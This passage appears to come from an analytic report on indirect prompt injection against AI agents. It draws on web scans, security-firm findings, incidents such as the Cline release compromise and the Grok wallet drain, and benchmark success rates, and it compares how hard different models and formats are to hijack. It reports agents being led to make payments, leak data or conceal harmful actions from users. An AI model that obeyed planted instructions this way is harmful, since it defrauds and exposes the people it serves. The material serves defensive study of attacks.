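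Google repeated the scan on several archives and found that detections in its malicious category rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so readers can't judge whether the rise was due to chance. Chance could easily explain a rise from 25 cases to 33, but is a much less likely explanation for a rise from 2,500 to 3,300. Even a real increase might come from more people running experiments.

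Common Crawl doesn't include most social media, because it skips pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers. Google said it would study social media separately, but it doesn't appear to have released that study as of December 2026.

A newer scan, Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*, examined 584,107 copies of llms.txt, a file in which a site can offer language models a short guide to its pages. Only software is likely to read these files. Keyword matching flagged 102 files as promotional and ten as classic prompt injections. The staff read the ten and found that only four were genuine. One belonged to a security researcher who had labelled it as a test, one asked the reader to become a catgirl, one was a joke about crawler logs, and one told the model to behave like a dog and fetch a second file. The staff judged that technically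 skilled people had planted all four to make a point.

In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) searched the headers of 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 archive. She found headers written for AI systems on 7,959 sites, and nearly all of these headers just told agents where to find something. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, 22 of which were pranks. The few that asked for real actions could work only on an agent able to carry them out, such as one with access to a database. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security for AI agents, so she had no commercial reason to understate the danger.

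### The scam page and the advertising reviewer

The clearest case of a criminal using injection for profit comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In December 2025 it found a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve it, apparently aimed at software that checks advertisements for scams before they run. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad checker.

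This scammer fits the rational choice perspective well. The money still comes from deceiving people, so the attack needs no money mule or buyer for stolen data. A successful injection lets an existing fraud reach more customers, and the scammer loses very little if it fails. The choice of target is odder under routine activity theory, because the ad checker holds nothing worth stealing and is the capable guardian between the scammer and the public. A company that ranks its agents only by the data and money they can reach would put an ad checker near the bottom.

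Unit 42's March 2026 report places this page in a wider collection, in which it counted 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing injections. It gives each aim's share of the collection but not the number of cases:

- Irrelevant output: 28.6%
- Data destruction: 14.2%
- Getting past content moderation: 9.5% in the text, 5.5% in the description of the chart
- Promoting a malicious site in search results: 8.1%
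- Keeping AI systems out: 8.1%
- Unauthorised transactions: 6.2%
- Everything else: 24.8%

The higher figure for moderation, 9.5%, is probably right. It brings the total of the shares to 99.5%, compared with 95.5% if the figure is 5.5%. The text also ranks this aim third, which would be wrong at 5.5%.

These shares look much more alarming than the results from Common Crawl, partly because Unit 42 rates severity by the harm an injection would do if it succeeded. A hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent with a database ever visits the page. Google judged similar text to be mostly pranks, so the two companies may have found much the same material and classified it differently.

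One page in Unit 42's examples tries to get agents to buy a $45 pair of running shoes, another to make a donation, and a third to pay for a subscription, while two related sites try to get them to send $5,000 through PayPal. Each attempt would pay the attacker directly if it worked. But an agent's owner or a payment company would question a $5,000 transfer, so an attacker who seriously expected to get paid would probably ask for less.

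### Two more security companies

One of the $5,000 pages also appears in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an April 2026 report from the security company Forcepoint. The report describes ten pages that Forcepoint found by searching for four stock phrases. Besides the PayPal request, the pages' aims include soliciting donations, stealing a software access key, deleting files, sending visitors to a particular site, and making an AI refuse to answer. Because the two companies' examples overlap, their reports aren't fully independent evidence.

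Several of the ten cases have a more innocent explanation, though Sewani reads them as proof that attackers are actively using injection as a weapon. The text with the request for an access key also contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so that page may well belong to a contest. Another injection is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani takes to be a disguise but which could just be a description. A third is an instruction to write a poem about corn.

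He also infers from shared templates that the attackers use organised tools. He calls one of his cases, hidden text that sends visitors to a particular site, one of the most widely deployed patterns in the wild. In the crawl by Khodayari and colleagues, the most common template with that aim occurred 1,262 times, all on one host, so an injection can look widespread even when a single person wrote it.

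Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports the steepest trend. Detections of longer malicious payloads (the attack text) rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts that Check Point observed. The company measured payload length, but its researchers reason that long payloads are more typical of attacks that arrive through documents, web pages and agents, so the increase suggests that indirect injection is becoming more important in practice.

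Check Point's publicity makes a stronger claim. A heading in *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* reports a fivefold rise in indirect prompt injections themselves, and a company press release calls the increase consistent with injection becoming "a routine attack path". That may be true, but the numbers could also have risen because a few customers began testing their own defences or because the company changed its detection rules. Three months is a short period in which to tell these explanations apart. The figure still deserves attention because it concerns text on its way into AI systems, whereas the web scans count text that AI systems may never read.

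### What these methods miss

Agents may never read an injection. Using traffic records from the marketing software company Ahrefs, Linehan (2026) found in *We Analyzed 137K Sites* that 97% of the llms.txt files studied received no requests in May 2026. An injection in one of those files would have reached no agents that month, so its expected gain in the model's formula would have been zero or negative, however well it was worded. Location also limits how many agents an injection on an ordinary page can reach. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones, with a concentration between ranks 100,000 and one million.

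Planted text may be far more common where agents gather. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Keane, 2026) examined 137,014 items from Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, and classified 13,799 of them, about one in ten, as injections. The study is a master's student's project with its own classification scheme, so its rate isn't directly comparable with one page in 124,000. Still, differences in definition alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap, and routine activity theory would predict more attempts where suitable targets are always present.

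Keyword searches are also biased toward injections that use well-known phrases, which are the ones current models have been trained most to resist. The attacks that OpenAI says now work best, such as a plausible office email, need not contain any of the 3,963 phrases. The scans therefore probably measure crude injections reasonably well but dangerous ones poorly. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for this reason, and add that their search would also miss most text in other languages and anything inside an image.

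Private channels are a bigger gap in scans of the public web, which measure broadcast attacks but miss almost all aimed ones. Someone who wants to hijack one company's email agent would send it an email. They have no reason to publish the attack on a website, where it would reach the wrong agents and might alert researchers. Even on the web, a site can show an injection to one company's agent and a clean page to everyone else. The first step is to classify the visitor, which some sites already do. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether they had classified a visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had identified the crawler as one.

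Security companies can see some of this private traffic, but they also sell protection against attacks. Unit 42 and Sewani both say that their employers' products protect customers from the attacks they describe. This commercial interest is a reason to trust their descriptions of what a page contains more than their judgments about who wrote it and how dangerous it is, particularly when they publish percentages without totals.

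### Comparison with the predictions

The first prediction was that attackers who want money would reuse a few templates. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections in the crawl by similar wording and found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total. This is weaker support for the prediction than it first appears, because they counted every copy, and a site that prints the same line on a thousand pages adds a thousand copies. Of the ten templates found on the most pages, five occurred on only one or two hosts, and those five make up more than a quarter of all injections in the study.

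Another template appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the total, and an unusual type of header appeared on 1,017. Each occurred almost exactly once per host, so one hosting company or one piece of software may have produced the whole set. Searching for known phrases also favours copied text. Unrelated sites clearly do reuse some text, since the most common template appeared on 373 hosts, but that template is an instruction to the AI to produce random numbers, which would not earn an attacker any money.

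A fairer test would count authors instead of copies and include only authors seeking money. The promotional injections come closest to such a group, but 541 of the 1,521 came from a single host. The rest are too mixed to show whether profit-seekers reuse text more than pranksters do.

The second prediction was that attackers would pursue easily monetised goals first, going after payments and saleable passwords before documents that need a particular buyer. The evidence is consistent with this but thin. Unit 42 and Sewani both found attempts to divert payments, and none of the scans found a series of attempts to steal documents with no obvious market. However, promotion was over 100 times as common as theft in the crawl. The model can explain this, because a business that persuades an AI to recommend it gets paid by ordinary customers and has nothing to launder. But this hardly counts as a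 success, since promotion wasn't among the goals the prediction named. Many forms of promotion are also legal, which attracts people who would never steal a password.

The advertising scam is relevant to the fourth prediction, that few criminals will switch to injection while deceiving people is still profitable. The scammer was still deceiving people, and used injection to do it. One page can't establish a pattern, and Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection. The scans don't record which deployments were attacked, so they can't test the other two predictions, about widely used agents and the concentration of attacks.

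Google's explanation for the scarcity of serious attacks is similar to the model's. Google argues that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that until recently injection was difficult and a hijacked AI often couldn't carry out the attacker's orders reliably. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate their own work. In the formula, these changes raise the value per success and lower the fixed cost.

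That explanation is sensible, but Google didn't measure either quantity, and it may have found so little for other reasons. Criminals may not have learned the technique yet, or they may be using it in email, which web crawlers don't scan. If growing profits are causing the increase, payment diversion and password theft should grow faster than file deletion, which earns the attacker nothing. Google's malicious category combines theft with destruction, so we can't tell from its 32% rise whether that is happening.

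## Confirmed attacks and the criminal market for injection tools

Testing the predictions about popular agents, concentration and switching requires cases of attacks on known deployments, and few are public. The cases below range from a theft recorded on a public blockchain to a planted file that never did anything. Only one is a prompt injection that certainly cost somebody money.

### A $3 licence key and a fake DeBank

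Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in early July 2026, describes two campaigns. In the first, an attacker ran a fake documentation site for a Python software library and manipulated search results so that agents looking for the library would find it. Hidden text on the page presented a $3 licence key as the fix for an error. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, and would get a worthless key.

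Few people would dispute a $3 charge, unlike the $5,000 charge on some of the pages Unit 42 found. But an attacker who charges $3 needs many victims, which may be why the same operator had ten GitHub repositories linked to similar sites. The bait included visa applications, restaurant bookings and trainers. One site's address suggests it is a runners' blog, and Unit 42 also found a page designed to sell running shoes to AI agents, so the two companies may have found the same operator.

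The licence page showed its payment options to human visitors too, so the scam didn't depend on agents. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received larger amounts than the page asked for, which Zscaler suspects came from earlier attacks.

Zscaler didn't identify any agent that had paid. It built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and ran it on 26 language models in a sandbox with no real money. The agent paid when running on four of them: two Llama models from Meta, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler calls its results "measurable real-world impact", which overstates what a sandbox test can show. The 15% of models that led to a payment is also not an estimate of the share of deployed agents that would pay, since some models have far more users than others and few sensible owners would let an agent spend without limit.

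The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site was meant to make AI systems recommend it as the real one. No model accepted the fake site when Zscaler also supplied the genuine one. When Zscaler left out the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. The hidden text didn't ask for a payment, so the attacker presumably wanted the AI's recommendation to send people to the fake site, where they would lose their money as in ordinary phishing.

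### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that had passed five million installs by early 2026. An attacker probably got in through a separate agent that Cline's developers had added in December 2025 to sort bug reports on GitHub. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the sorting agent, which ran on Claude, could execute commands while reading it. The sorting agent had few permissions of its own, but it shared temporary storage with the system that published new versions of Cline, so an attacker could get from one to the other.

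Security researcher Adnan Khan says in *Clinejection* that he reported the flaw on January 1, 2026 and spent five weeks trying to get an answer. He went public on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong one. On February 17, somebody used the still-active credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours.

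The attack required little beyond some knowledge of how software projects publish releases. Other researchers had already described this kind of misconfiguration, and Khan had released a tool that automated the hardest step. The possible reward was very large, because a malicious update could have reached millions of developers, many of whom keep passwords and access keys on their machines. Yet the attacker installed something harmless, and according to the AI Incident Database, Cline found no evidence that user data was exposed. Perhaps the attacker wanted attention, was testing the access before selling it, or lost their nerve. Rational choice theory can fit any of these explanations after the fact, which is a good reason not to count the case as evidence for the theory.

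It isn't certain that prompt injection was involved. Khan found signs of tampering in Cline's release system between January 31 and February 3, before he had made anything public. He considers the sorting agent the most obvious way in but says the entry route is unclear. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also reports that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker obtained the credential. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a post from another blog, has a more definite headline. The post reports about 4,000 downloads, some of which may have come from automated systems rather than developers' machines.

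### Grok's wallet

The clearest theft took place in May 2026 on the social network X, where xAI's AI system, Grok, replies to posts. Bankrbot, a separate cryptocurrency service, carries out transfers that users request in posts, and it had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reports that an attacker sent Grok a disguised request, which Grok decoded in a public reply addressed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens.

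BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the tokens at roughly $150,000, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at up to $200,000. Anyone who could get Grok to post the right sentence could spend the tokens, and Bankr's founder told BeInCrypto that nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

This case fits the model of target choice well. Anyone can see balances on a public blockchain, so the attacker could check how much money the wallet held before starting. The attack seems to have required only a post and the gift of a digital collectible that unlocked the wallet's transfer tools.

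Everybody could also see where the tokens went. Bankr says that about 80% of the money came back. AMBCrypto puts the figure at 80% to 88% and attributes the return to public pressure, but cautions that official statements hadn't fully verified the details. If the rest never came back, the attacker kept between $18,000 and $40,000, which is a lot for a social media post but much less than the headlines suggest. In the formula's terms, the attacker cashed out nearly everything and then had to return most of it.

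Attackers can steal an agent's money without fooling the agent. In March 2025, the trading bot AiXBT lost 55.5 ether, then worth about $105,000. According to the security firm Zealynx, attackers broke into the operators' control panel and entered two transfer orders, which the bot carried out as if they had come from its owners. Training the model to resist injection would not have prevented the theft, and a ranking of agents by vulnerability to injection could have placed AiXBT near the bottom.

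### Planted files and malicious add-ons

In October 2026 the company Forever Security reported finding a file in a customer's Downloads folder that contained instructions for coding agents to install known malware (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). Forever says it stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't work out how the file had got there. A website may have dropped it on thousands of computers, or someone may have chosen this customer, so it is unclear whether the attack was broadcast or aimed.

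Attackers can also publish malicious instructions openly and wait for people to install them. Agents increasingly use add-ons called skills, small packages of instructions and code that users download from public marketplaces. The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories*, the number ESET considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000 in the first half of 2026, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000. One set of tools, advertised for legitimate security testing, could also steal credentials.

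That is about one malicious skill in 300, compared with one injection in 124,000 web pages. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because ESET's category includes ordinary malware as well as text that overrides the user's instructions. Still, criminals have reason to prefer a marketplace, because a user who installs a skill has already decided to trust it, and the attacker may not need to fool the model at all. The increase is harder to interpret, because the marketplaces may have grown quickly over the same six months. ESET also counted listings, not victims.

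The people behind an injection aren't always criminals. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba's cloud division had been sending prompts to visiting agents to try to get local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company described this as an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop. A company with customers has reason to care about bad publicity, unlike an anonymous thief, so the press and the customers seem to have acted as the handler that attacks on agents usually lack.

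### A demonstration on Amazon's platform

Researchers have demonstrated attacks with larger consequences than any of these, but a demonstration isn't direct evidence of what criminals choose. In October 2026 the security company Zenity published an attack on AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the researchers set up a simple agent of their own and got its access credentials by asking for them in an ordinary chat. By default, those credentials worked for every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including internal ones not meant to be public. The researchers could read private conversations, download source code and plant false memories in other agents.

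Amazon made the first step harder in February 2026 and reduced the default credentials' permissions sometime between late June and late September. It disputes that the behaviour was a vulnerability, calling it "expected and documented". An agent whose owner had given it narrow credentials would have exposed only itself.

The demonstration matters for estimating an agent's value. A public agent that answers questions about opening hours has almost nothing worth stealing, but if its credentials also work on the agent that handles contracts, it is worth about as much to an attacker as the contracts are. Cline's bug sorter was valuable for the same reason. An outsider would find this kind of access hard to see in advance, though Cline's configuration was public. Defenders can check for it from inside, but they would miss it if they valued each agent only by its own permissions.

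### What criminals advertise

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from July 2026, describes injection tools for sale on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions, and sellers plan to put such instructions in online advertisements too. Most of the samples are meant to send a company's files to the attacker. The calendar invitations are probably the most worrying because, unlike ordinary phishing, they can work without the victim making a mistake. An invitation can appear in a calendar without the recipient accepting it, and the recipient's agent may then read it without anyone clicking on anything.

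Proofpoint calls these techniques "still experimental" and doubts whether an agent would process the text in one of the PDF samples. It also says that criminals have moved toward attacking AI systems less than many security leaders expected. It speculates that criminals have too little incentive to change while deceiving people works so well.

Two other companies looked at criminal forums in 2026 and found different products for sale. The samples in Sophos' *AI in the underground* include voice bots for phone fraud, shared access to commercial models and AI-branded malware, but no kits for hijacking other people's agents. Forum users did discuss "jailbreaking", or getting a model to break its own rules for the person using it. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* likewise found a market in chatbots for criminals, stolen AI accounts and deepfakes that defeat identity checks. It says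 attackers might exploit companies' agents, but reports no product that targets them.

These reports don't necessarily conflict. Sophos drew most of its examples from March and April, Rapid7 published in June and Proofpoint in July, so the tools may have been new. The companies probably also read different forums, and Sophos and Rapid7 were asking how criminals use AI, not how they attack it. The most reasonable reading is that injection tools exist but make up a small part of the criminal trade in AI.

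An advertisement is weaker evidence, because the asking price doesn't show that anybody paid it, and a buyer who did pay may have got something useless. Criminals regularly cheat each other. Rapid7 says that modern tools sold as WormGPT, a famous criminal chatbot that its creator shut down in 2023, share no code with the original and are often thin layers over commercial models. Sophos found a forum administrator presenting a malware tool in nearly the same words as a post on X from the day before. The seller of an injection generator collects $150 a month whether or not the buyer hijacks anything, so selling one could be profitable even if using it never is. A subscriber would have to trick 50 agents a month into paying $3 each to cover the fee.

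Some products in these markets could make injection more profitable even though they weren't designed for it. The operators of Leak Bazaar, a service Sophos describes, claim to sort stolen corporate data automatically and sell buyers only the parts they want. Sophos hasn't validated the claim, but if the service works, a thief with a confidential merger plan would no longer have to find a buyer personally. Thieves would then turn a larger share of stolen documents into money, whether they stole them through injection or some other way.

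### The cases by effort, reward and risk

The entries under risk are mostly inferences from how each attack worked, because only the Grok case gives any indication of what happened to the attacker.

| Case | Effort | Possible reward | Risk to attacker | Confirmed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake licence key | Ten websites, manipulated search results | $3 per payment | Closed accounts and websites | None |
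| Fake DeBank site | One website, manipulated search results | Probably visitors' cryptocurrency | Losing the web address | None |
| Cline release | GitHub account, public tools, some expertise | Access to millions of developers' computers | Traces in public logs | Unwanted software, about 4,000 downloads; no known theft |
| Grok's wallet | A small gift and a post | $150,000 to $200,000 | Public transfer, pressure to repay | Up to a fifth of the money, after repayments |
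| File in Downloads folder | One file, unknown delivery | Whatever the malware could take | Unknown | None |
| Malicious skills | A marketplace listing | Passwords, files, control of a computer | Removal of the listing | No count of victims |

None of these attacks looks expensive, but there may be expensive ones that were never made public. An expensive, careful attack on a bank's internal agent would be much less likely to end up in a blog post.

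### Why some attacks become public

The best-documented cases left evidence that outsiders could examine. Anyone can follow a transfer on a blockchain, inspect a GitHub project's history or compare two versions of a published package. But if a hijacked email agent forwards a spreadsheet to a stranger, the only record may be in the company's own logs. The company may never check them, and if it does, it may have good reasons not to disclose what it finds. Coding and cryptocurrency may therefore be prominent in the table because attackers prefer those targets, or only because researchers can more easily see attacks on them.

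Security companies' reports are also biased, because they mostly cover what the companies' products or researchers caught. The attack using Forever's planted file failed, and Zscaler's campaigns have no known victims among agents. Successful versions of these attacks, if there are any, are less likely to be reported because nobody stopped them.

Incident databases can also overstate harm. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-written entry in one such database, states that the campaigns Zscaler described caused unauthorised payments and financial losses, but Zscaler reported payments only in its own sandbox tests. A news article by Mascellino (2026) distinguished the campaigns from the tests. A researcher who counted the database's entries would include a theft that nobody has shown to have happened.

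### Popular agents, concentration and switching

According to the model, attackers seeking money would go after widely used agents first. The Cline and Grok cases are weak evidence for this, even though both products are popular. The agent that the attacker apparently hijacked at Cline was a one-off installation that few people had heard of, and it was attractive because the software it could reach was popular. Grok's millions of users were irrelevant to the thief, who wanted one wallet. Forever's tests are somewhat better evidence, because files similar to the one Forever found could hijack both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, so an attacker could reach the users of two popular products with much the same trick. However, attacks on obscure agents would get less press, and nobody has counted them.

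Six cases are too few to test the concentration prediction, which was that attackers would keep returning to a few deployments. Most of the cases involve coding or cryptocurrency agents, but that is clustering by agent type rather than by deployment, and visibility alone could explain it. Only Cline shows any sign of repeated attacks on one deployment, and the same person may have tampered with its release system in early February and published the altered version two weeks later.

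Slow switching has the most support. Proofpoint, which monitors criminals, sees most of them still targeting people. The scammers who have adopted injection seem to have added it to frauds they could run anyway. The licence page charged humans as well as agents, the fake DeBank site worked only if a human believed the recommendation, and the advertising scam that Unit 42 found used injection to get a conventional fraud past a reviewer. These cases suggest that a fraudster who already has a website can add a hidden paragraph with almost no extra work and keep the old income. That makes adopting injection easier than in the model, which treated switching as a choice between two sources of income.

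This evidence doesn't show that weak incentives are the reason. Criminals may lack the skill, as forum users' requests for basic help with AI might suggest, or there may not yet be enough agents with money to spend. If skill is the obstacle, a working $150 generator would remove it, and attacks should rise soon after such tools spread, even while phishing remains profitable. If phishing income keeps criminals from switching, the tools should sell poorly until that income falls.

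## Controlled tests of how hard different agents are to hijack

If criminals avoid prompt injection because they lack the skill, it matters how much skill and persistence a hijacking takes. Researchers can measure this without waiting for a crime by attacking an agent many times in a controlled setting and counting how often it does what the attacker wants. The share of attempts that work is the attack success rate, which is also a term in the expected-gain formula. People often use this rate to grade the agent, but it can also be used to estimate the attacker's effort.

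### Turning a success rate into effort

If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another, an attacker will need 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. That is 100 attempts at a success rate of 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Although both rates are low, the lower one means ten times as much work for the attacker.

The extra work matters most in an aimed attack. An attacker who writes each email by hand may need months to make another 900 attempts, and someone could notice any one of them. A broadcast attacker can make that many attempts with a single page.

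An attacker needs 1/p attempts only on average. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an attacker with a 1% success rate still has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

Real attempts are rarely independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test in which attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with 100. The 4.7% is probably an average of easy cases and very hard ones, and an attacker who has already failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one.

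This can make 1/p badly misleading. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed against half of all agents and 0.1% succeed against the other half. The average success rate is about 5%, which suggests 20 attempts. But the easy agents take 10 attempts on average and the hard ones take 1,000, so an attacker who picks an agent at random and keeps trying until it is hijacked needs an average of 505. Switching to another agent after a few dozen failures would take far fewer attempts, as long as another agent is available.

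Attackers can also learn from their failures. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, from the cloud-computing company Lambda, describes a contest between attacking and defending agents that Lambda ran with UC Berkeley. In one match, the attacker's early approaches failed, but a revised version worked in the tenth round.

Broadcast attacks have a different problem. Copies of the same agent behave alike, so a page may fool thousands of them or none. The average income is the same as if the copies were independent, but most pages would earn nothing and a few would earn a lot. An attacker with little money could easily run out before finding one that works.

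### Injections taken from real websites

The least demanding test used text that people had actually planted. Khodayari and colleagues took pages containing 100 of the injections from their web search, each in four formats, and asked 13 language models to summarise them. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 trials, or about 1.6%.

The format in which the models received a page made a large difference to how often they followed injections. They followed 3.9% of the injections when software had reduced the page to plain text, and the smallest models followed 8%. The overall rate fell to 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, and to 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. Most of these injections are hidden from human visitors. A model can tell this from the code, but not from plain text, where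 a hidden instruction looks like any other sentence.

Some models also failed because the input was too long. About 20% of the HTML trials and 26% of the raw-response trials ended in an error, and Khodayari and colleagues warn against mistaking these failures for resistance. But the errors can't explain most of the gap, because leaving out the failed trials raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4% and the raw-response rate to about 0.3%.

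An attacker usually can't tell which format a deployment uses, so they can't fully judge how hard it will be to hijack. Someone who tested their injections before planting them would presumably succeed more often than these rates suggest. The models had no tools, so the trials show only that an answer changed. In six trials, a model warned about the injection and then followed it anyway.

### A public competition

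*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition with a $40,000 prize pool run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies helped design the scenarios. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and then gave its user an answer that didn't reveal it.

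| Agent type | Success rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, such as email, shopping and home devices | 4.82% | 21 |
| Computer use, through a screen, mouse and keyboard | 3.13% | 32 |
| Coding | 2.51% | 40 |

The choice of model mattered more than the type of agent. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (one in 200 attempts) to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about one in 12). If everything else were equal, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 would need 17 times as many users as one built on Gemini 2.5 Pro to be as good a target for a broadcast attack.

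The prize pool works out at less than $5 per success, which suggests that the necessary labour isn't scarce. It isn't a proper estimate of cost, because many entrants must have worked for little or nothing. Entrants could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a criminal would lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, but a better attacker could exceed them, as tests on newer models show.

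### Coding, browser and email agents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on how the company tested the model, has the most detailed recent figures by product type. Anthropic published it in September and released a successor in November, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had practised on the same scenarios. For browsers, it reused attacks that testers had developed against an older Claude model. The safeguards in the table scan incoming text for injections, and for browsers they also check the agent's actions.

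| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios with a success, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 / 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 / 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 / 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 / 0 of 110 |

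The two coding rows describe the same agent in the same 40 scenarios. After Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the expected number of attempts needed to hijack the agent fell from about 11 to fewer than 2. A success rate therefore applies only to a particular attacker and agent, and it can go out of date even if the agent doesn't change.

Even the order of the product types changes between tests. In this table, coding looks far easier to attack than computer use, but the order was reversed when Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with 1,804 attacks left over from its competitions. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding, and never in tool use. Neither test is a sound basis for concluding that criminals should prefer one type of agent.

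An attacker may not be facing the model named on the product. When a filter detects dangerous hacking content, Anthropic passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. None of the attacks worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although those may have been easier to handle safely.

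The 0% for browsers is a good result, but with no successes in 1,100 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.27%, and higher if attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The invented broadcast attack in the model of target choice broke even at 0.1%, so a test of this size can't show whether such an attack would be profitable.

Results from different dates are also hard to compare. When Claude Opus 5 launched, attacks on it had a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rate for the same model was 4.8% in the September card, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks. Comparing companies is even harder. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's system card for the older GPT-5.2 didn't break down success rates by type of agent or show how they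 rose with repeated attempts.

None of these figures measures email separately, though aimed attacks seem especially likely there. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a way to test email agents but gives no success rates. Google simulates an agent that can read and send email, and gives it an invented conversation in which the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker.

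Google's software writes the malicious email, measures how well it works and improves it repeatedly. It then tests the result on many conversations that the attacker hasn't seen. This is a sensible way to estimate the risk from a broadcast attack, in which one message has to work on strangers' inboxes. But two of Google's three techniques use the model's probability scores to guide the improvements. Outsiders often can't get those scores, so the method may understate how many attempts a criminal would need.

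### Reusing an attack on another model or task

An attacker who has spent 200 attempts on one agent will want to reuse the result. If it works on other agents, switching targets takes very little effort.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on the original models and two others. How well an attack worked depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to hijack, had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest to hijack, never worked on Opus 4.5.

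Attackers can therefore move to an easier target with little extra work, but those who have only beaten weak agents may have to start again on a harder one. If a company hardens its agent, attackers who had already beaten it could probably reuse their old methods on a competitor's weaker agent, although agents that share a model may also share its improvements. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, but the same pattern held across most of the models.

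Some attacks also work on unrelated tasks. One family of nearly identical attacks, all written by one entrant, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In the contest that Lambda ran, 46% of the 1,433 winning attacks fell into four general types, which together won in 14 of 21 scenarios. The same basic deception could mislead an agent that approves expenses and one that orders industrial supplies. Each of the other six types won mostly in a single scenario, so specialised attacks are still useful.

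One team in Lambda's contest built its attacker to recognise each practice scenario and produce an attack tailored to it. When the organisers switched to new scenarios, that team fell at least 13 places, while a team with a general-purpose attacker rose at least 13. This is only weak evidence that attackers gain more from developing general methods, because it comes from two teams and all the agents ran on one small open model.

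Reuse isn't fully reliable either. About 9% of Lambda's winning attacks had an almost identical version that failed, often differing by a single word. An attacker can't assume that a method will still work after a small change in the target, and would have to put some effort into checking.

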